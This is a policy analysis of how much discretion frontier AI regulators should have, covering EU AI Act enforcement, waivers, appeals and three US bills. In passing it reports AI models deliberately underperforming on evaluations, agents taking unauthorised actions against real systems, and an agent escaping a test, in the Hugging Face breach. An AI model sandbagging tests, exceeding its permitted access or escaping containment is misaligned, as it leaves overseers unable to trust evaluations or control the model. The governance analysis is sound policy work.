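A hypothetical example shows why credibility matters. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If skipping a precaution would save it €100 million and it cared only about money, it would take the precaution only if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above one in six. Years of dialogue without a fine would lower its estimate of that chance, though a single fine could raise every developer's estimate.

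A regulator can, however, act early without imposing early fines. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, as a precedent. Its main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they still made platforms take compliance more seriously, though he gives no measurement of that effect.

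The Commission's conduct since August has not matched either side's worst fears. It sent binding requests within three weeks, and in September a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The Commission also has many steps available between a warning and a ban, unlike the hypothetical evaluation authority. The two sides would differ over how to treat a company that answers every question politely but still does not comply. The larger providers' reluctance to share information during the year without penalties suggests that dialogue alone would not be enough, although the evidence for that reluctance is one official's remark.

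### Pressure from Washington

A company's home government can also put pressure on a regulator. In September 2025, civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president that President Trump was threatening tariffs and export controls against countries that regulated American technology companies (AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025)). A trade deal a few weeks earlier had seemed to leave the EU's digital laws unchanged. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition among large platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

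In the bargaining model, such threats reduce N, the regulator's net gain from imposing a restriction or penalty. Suppose that fining an American developer would be worth €200 million to the Commission in better compliance, but would create a one in ten chance of tariffs costing Europe €5 billion. The expected cost of the tariffs is €500 million, so N falls to minus €300 million and the Commission does not impose the fine, even if the developer never asked for help.

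The AI Office is particularly exposed to this pressure because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. The same leaders can weigh a fine on an AI company against a tariff on European cars. A separate agency with no responsibility for trade could ignore the tariff more easily.

The threats are well documented, but there is little evidence that they have weakened enforcement. The Commission fined Google despite the previous year's threats, and in September Google stopped favouring its other services in its search results. The first requests under the AI Act went out about a month after Trump's warning. The EU did postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). But the Commission had tied that proposal to whether technical standards were ready,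 and the delay left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the writer Anton Leicht nevertheless considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. If he is right, there may be little evidence of it in the record, because the Act does not require the Commission to explain why it has not opened a case. If the Commission delays its decision on OpenAI and Anthropic until January, the cause could be American pressure or the time it takes to read replies that arrived in late November.

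### Evaluators that cannot punish

Most of the bodies that evaluate AI models have no penalties to withhold. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction imposed a binding evaluation duty on developers, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found. The working paper covers rules as of July 30, 2026, and does not measure these bodies' practical influence.

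An evaluator that cannot fine a developer or bar a model has no penalty to waive or threaten. Developers therefore have less to lose by being candid with it, and its officials have little to offer in return for a favour. But the evaluator still chooses what to test and what to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has neither power, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A developer whose model appears in such an account may lose customers.

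The main weakness of these bodies is that they rely on developers for access, and the White House's request to delay British testing showed that a third party can interfere with that access. The Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses. Under the July rules, it may ask for a model's weights and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity. In September it was still building secure environments for its own tests.

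The Commission has more discretion over how to respond to a bad result because it can both test and punish. An evaluator that cannot impose sanctions can publish the result and leave a government to explain why it did nothing. The Commission can instead open a private dialogue, since none of the four articles requires it to publish evaluation results. It may appoint outside experts to run the tests, but they must keep any sensitive information they see confidential.

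## Designing discretion for a frontier AI authority

An American bank supervisor must close a critically undercapitalised bank or explain in writing why it has not. The AI Office has no comparable duty when a model does badly on a test. A legislature that creates a frontier AI authority has to choose between these approaches or combine them. Capability tests are noisy and go out of date quickly, so an authority that followed them mechanically would make mistakes that a sensible official could avoid. But the official would oversee only a few firms, with billions of dollars at stake, and would rely on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Under those conditions, the official could easily abuse the freedom to correct such mistakes.

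Suppose the hypothetical evaluation authority gives each model 40 attempts at a task that stands in for planning a biological weapon. The statute counts eight successes, or 20 per cent, as crossing the danger threshold. A model with a true success rate of 15 per cent should pass, but by chance it would fail about 24 per cent of tests. A model with a true rate of 25 per cent should fail, but it would pass about 18 per cent. With 80 attempts and a threshold of 16, these error rates would drop to about 14 and 12 per cent, but the developer would wait longer for a result.

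More attempts do not help if the model underperforms on purpose. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on evaluations they recognised. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists this behaviour among the ways frontier AI differs from the industries older forms of oversight were built for, along with its speed, its spread across borders and the difficulty of undoing harm.

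### Supervision or fixed rules

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Wills argues for supervision, by which he means strong powers to gather information and wide discretion to act on it. The law would forbid developers from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

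Wills mainly argues that nobody yet knows which rules to write. Many of the worst risks are still speculative, and supervisors can watch for them without holding back useful products. Supervisors would also learn about unannounced models that developers use internally, which a test before public release would catch late or miss. Wills adds that companies will be more forthcoming if they know that candour brings lighter oversight. This is Harrington's enforcement leverage again, and the risk is that officials could also use lighter oversight to reward other favours.

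Wills acknowledges that supervisors may act arbitrarily, interfere too much or defer to an industry that could pay them far more, but he still supports supervision. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer GovAI paper that his post summarises, argues that governments should use supervision only if no other approach would work, supervision itself would work, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. It concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. But the size of those risks depends on the legal limits on officials, so nobody can judge the third condition for supervision in general.

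*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles. Specific rules make developers' obligations clear and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and can encourage box-ticking. Broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems "safe and secure", adapt better but leave developers unsure how to comply. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

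That recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. None of them is about whether officials would use vague principles for their own ends. A principle as vague as "safe and secure" would give an official who wanted an unrelated favour much more leverage than a detailed protocol would, so the case for rules is stronger than the chapter's framework suggests.

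The most automatic proposal would build the rule into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor to monitor it. Such devices could require regular capability tests during training and stop the training once a model crossed a threshold. But someone would still have to write and update the rules, and the report calls making tests robust to models trained to underperform a very difficult open problem. Until someone solves it, the hardware would strictly enforce the test results even if the tests were flawed.

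A legislature can decide separately how precise the test should be and how much freedom officials should have once they have the result, though much of this debate treats these as one question. It could let experts revise the test every few months and still fix by statute what happens to a model that fails. Experts would then keep their discretion over the test, where knowledge changes fastest, while the officials who negotiate with developers would have less power to excuse a failure or use it to extract concessions.

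### An automatic start and a temporary waiver

If a restriction takes effect only when an official acts, the official can spare a developer by doing nothing, as the FDA did with Red No. 3. A statute can instead impose the restriction as soon as the testers file a failing result, so that an official who wanted to spare the developer would have to sign a waiver. The drawback is that safe models will sometimes be delayed. If a developer loses $20 million in sales a day, the invented figure used earlier, a ten-day wait for a second test would cost it $200 million.

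The waiver should expire after, say, 30 days, so that a favour granted in a hurry doesn't last for years. But each renewal gives the official another chance to ask the developer for something, much as each short TikTok extension preserved the threat of a ban. The statute could limit this by requiring the official to renew the waiver whenever the developer still meets the published conditions. It should also forbid any waiver that lets a developer publish a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed.

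Developers will try to stay just below any fixed threshold. Mehta, whose proposal borrows from Basel III, the international bank capital standards, points out that banks reduced their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure that a standard method gives. Mehta would similarly make AI developers disclose a standard risk score beside their own, so that anyone could see a suspicious gap.

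Mehta also wants requirements to tighten when capabilities are rising quickly, partly because developers would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold. To decide when to move it, he proposes "guided discretion", under which a public index tracks the pace of progress and officials keep the final say but must explain their decision with reference to the index. He concedes that AI has nothing like a balance sheet to audit, so the index might give false assurance. But even a rough index would make it harder for an official to single out one developer for tighter rules and justify this as caution.

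The authority should publish its reasons for waivers as well. GAO could not judge the NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse keep running because the NRC had not written down its reasons. Published reasons also show the next developer what the authority will accept. But a full account of a model's weakness could help an attacker, and details of the test could help a developer train a model to pass it. The authority will therefore have to remove some material, and should say what kind and why. Officials may respond by giving reasons vague enough to fit any case, which is a good argument for letting an independent reviewer see the full version.

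### Conditions, rivals and the misuse of safety powers

A nexus rule would forbid the authority from lifting a restriction in return for anything that does not reduce the danger the test measured. It would rule out the data centre trade in the earlier bargaining example, but also some trades that benefit the public, such as free use of the model in hospitals.

The statute should name a narrow danger, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, instead of referring to "national security", because a broad definition would allow almost any demand.

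Mehta treats this kind of abuse as a separate design problem. He notes that AI governance proposals often address the risk of companies capturing the regulator, but rarely the threat from the regulator itself. An official with great power over developers could use safety reports to spy on their capabilities, press them to help the intelligence services, order them to build in secret access, or punish those that had fallen out of political favour. The danger is greater when a reporting system starts out voluntary and cooperative, because a later government could make it compulsory without changing how it works.

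His remedies include penalizing the use of safety data for other purposes and collecting less of it. The coordinating body would receive evidence about capabilities and security but not model weights or user data. But testers with access to the weights can find things that outsiders miss. One compromise would be to let testers examine the weights on the developer's premises without keeping a copy.

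Mehta also proposes that the powers expire unless the legislature renews them. This would give legislators a regular chance to end the powers of an authority that had abused them. As each expiry date approached, though, developers would have less reason to cooperate with officials who might soon lose their powers.

Equal treatment of comparable models would make retaliation harder. If two models get the same result on the same test, the authority should restrict both or explain the difference. This rule would have bound Commerce in June 2026, when it restricted Fable 5 but not the rival models that could find the same software flaws. The authority would have to test the rivals too, which takes time, and an official under pressure could satisfy the rule by restricting no one. The temptation to do so would be strongest if every leading model failed at once. Officials might then enforce nothing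 stricter than a common deadline for developers to fix the weakness while their models stay on sale.

### Testers, appeals and complaints from outsiders

Making a restriction automatic shifts the pressure to the testers without removing it. In the 40-attempt example, a tester could turn a failure into a pass by deciding that one of the eight successes did not count. The statute should therefore assign testing to a body that does not answer to the officials who grant waivers. The drawbacks are that information would move more slowly between two bodies and that each could blame the other after a mistake.

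Private testers are another option. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an independent body audit each model against a defined standard and that a regulator have authority to block models that cannot meet it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI law, proposes three measures to keep private auditors independent of the companies they examine. Developers would pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator, auditors could earn only a limited share of their revenue from any one developer, and auditors would be rotated. Government examiners would always do some of the work themselves so that they could check the private results.

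Developers need a fast appeal, because an official's leverage grows with every day that a mistaken restriction lasts. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed time limit. A judge with a few days to decide may misunderstand a technical dispute, so a specialist tribunal might do better. The tribunal would also need the power to keep a model off the market until it ruled, so that the developer could not publish the weights first.

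Appeals by developers will not expose leniency. The statute could let rivals, customers and campaign groups appeal against a waiver, but rivals might do so only to delay a competitor, and the threat of constant litigation could deter officials from granting sensible waivers. In the United States, most people endangered by a waiver would lack standing in federal court. A public advocate, an official whose job is to contest leniency, could take such cases to the tribunal instead. The advocate would need access to the unpublished reasons, and a fixed term of office so that a government that wanted a waiver could not dismiss the advocate for challenging it.

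### Steps between a warning and a ban

Braithwaite warned that agencies with only drastic sanctions seldom use them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), one of three bills compared below, lists several intermediate measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving operations that depend on the model to an earlier version.

But a choice between measures gives officials more to bargain with. An official who wanted a favour could offer to disable a capability instead of suspending the whole model. The statute could tie each step to a result, for example by limiting a model to vetted customers at 20 per cent and barring it at 40 per cent. Officials would lose some flexibility, but developers would know in advance which restriction each result would bring.

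### One borderline result under three regimes

Suppose that a model succeeds in exactly eight of its 40 attempts, so nobody can be confident which side of the threshold its true rate lies on. The legislature could have chosen any of these regimes:

- **Automatic:** the bar starts at once and lasts 30 days, and nobody can shorten it.
- **Free discretion:** the official decides whether to bar the model, for how long and on what terms, and publishes nothing.
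- **Bounded discretion:** the bar starts at once, and a separate testing body must run another 40 attempts within ten days. The bar ends if the combined result falls below 20 per cent. The official can waive it for up to 30 days, but only with published reasons and related conditions, and a tribunal rules on appeals within five days.

The outcome depends on who holds the office. In this table, a timid official is one who fears a fight with the developer and its customers.

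| Official | Automatic | Free discretion | Bounded discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30-day bar, even if another test would clear the model | Second test, then a decision that fits the result | Much the same, with more paperwork |
| Timid | 30-day bar | Release, with no finding on record | Bar until the second test, unless the official publicly defends a waiver |
| Self-serving | 30-day bar, if the official cannot influence the test | Release in return for the data centre | A secret deal is still possible but much riskier |

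A careful official does best with free discretion, but only slightly better than with bounded discretion. Bounded discretion would also allow a second test, and a waiver during that test if the developer's safeguards looked strong. Its limits would be a bigger problem if the testers noticed a danger that the statute did not mention, such as an unexpected ability to carry out cyberattacks. The official could not make the waiver conditional on fixing the danger, and would have to ask the developer to act voluntarily or ask the legislature to change the law.

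A bar that starts automatically helps timid officials most, because it stays in place if they do nothing, while releasing the model early requires a signature and an explanation. Other officials would be more afraid of being blamed for an attack, and with free discretion they might bar every borderline model indefinitely. Bounded discretion limits that mistake too, because the second test can end the bar without the official's approval.

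With free discretion, the developer would give the self-serving official the $300 million data centre to escape a 30-day bar that would cost it $600 million. With bounded discretion, a developer confident of passing the second test would refuse, because waiting would cost it at most $200 million. A developer that expected to fail again might still want the deal, but the official would have to invent a safety reason for the waiver and hope that the public advocate believed it. The limits therefore protect developers with safe models from extortion better than they protect the public from a corrupt bargain over a dangerous model.

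These results depend on the invented numbers. If the second test took 30 days instead of ten, refusing the self-serving official would cost as much under bounded discretion as under the automatic regime, so the deadline would protect nobody. The case for bounded discretion also assumes that legislators cannot tell who will hold the office. If they could be sure that officials would be careful, they would have little reason to pay for a tribunal and an advocate.

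### Three bills before Congress

The Kill Switch Act is one of several American proposals for new powers over frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow emergency restrictions on a model, and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require testing before release. The table summarises the bills as introduced.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
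|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | The Energy Department runs the tests, but nobody rules on the results |
| What allows a restriction | An imminent risk of catastrophe | A serious incident outside testing | Failure to take part in the testing programme |
| What is automatic | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days | Companies must keep the ability to shut models down and must report incidents within 15 days | A ban on release for developers that do not take part, and a fine of at least $1 million a day |
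| What officials can waive | They need not issue an order | They need not issue an order, and can choose a milder one | Nothing, though they choose what material to request |
| Who can appeal | The developer, first to Commerce and later to a court | The company, to the secretary and to a federal appeals court | The bill creates no appeal |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to bounded discretion, at least for a developer facing a restriction. Under the Act, a model poses a catastrophic risk, roughly, if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each order would have to describe the danger, set criteria for lifting the restriction and suggest a fix if one exists. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria or the risk had passed, a requirement much like a nexus rule. Commerce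 would publish final orders, explaining any redactions, and would send Congress every order within three days.

The main weakness is the initial provisional order, which the secretary could issue on a preliminary judgment. The developer could ask for a hearing, where Commerce would have to show adequate evidence, but the secretary would decide the case and could choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. If the secretary withdrew the provisional order before then, a court might never consider whether it was lawful. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, so a similar order could end before any court reviewed it. At $20 million a day, a 45-day order would cost the hypothetical developer $900 million, more than enough to make the data centre bargain attractive.

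The same bill would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer avoid the bill's procedures by sending an export-control letter on that ground, though they might still cite another, such as foreign espionage. The bill does not expressly require Commerce to treat comparable models alike. But if the department has published test methods, it would have to apply them before making the finding required for a final order, which would make it harder to invent a standard for one company.

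The bill does less to prevent leniency. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private verifiers to assess their safety measures. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would be free to do nothing and would not have to explain why. An outsider who challenged that inaction in court would probably lose under *Heckler*. State attorneys general could sue developers that broke their reporting and auditing duties, which would give the public some protection if federal officials were too friendly with the industry.

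The Kill Switch Act would not let the homeland security secretary act on a failed pre-release test, because the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, a loss of control, and unintended conduct by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It questions whether the bill would have covered that breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The secretary could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agent had escaped, but the bill leaves this open to dispute.

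An order under the Kill Switch Act would have to be proportionate to the incident, but it would have no expiry date and no stated conditions for lifting it. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. Delay would therefore favour the restriction, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would eventually free the developer. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. These terms would give a self-serving official considerable leverage.

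Defying a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company whose model brought in more than $7.3 billion a year would earn more than the penalty by keeping it running. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, so a company could not count on paying the penalty and continuing to run the model.

The Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to an automatic rule, but only participation would be automatic. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to join the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over what the department requested, possibly including the model's weights. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done terribly in the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the department would have no power to regulate these systems, but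 describes the duty to supply information, which is backed by fines, as a regulatory scheme in practice.

The department would therefore have no ban to waive in exchange for concessions after a bad result. It could still gain leverage before the result, because the bill does not define when a developer has done enough to count as participating and sets no deadline for finishing a test. An official could keep asking for more material while the developer lost sales, and the developer could challenge the requests only under general administrative law. A time limit and a definition of participation would remove much of this leverage without changing the bill's purpose, which is to give Congress evidence for a permanent system.

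The bills also differ in who could widen their reach. The Energy Department would need Congress to approve any new definition of the models covered. Commerce could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power and company size, which would exempt more developers, but could not lower them. The homeland security secretary would have to update the Kill Switch Act's definitions every year and could broaden or narrow them. These updates would help the law keep up with the technology, but the secretary might also use them to cover a company in retaliation.

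None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. The Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, although its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in January. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) records no action on the Senate bill after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends, and supporters must then reintroduce them.

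The FRONTIER Act may change before then. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. On November 19 Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but a week later she had not published the text. Her change would matter most if federal officials were lenient, because states could still enforce stricter duties of their own.
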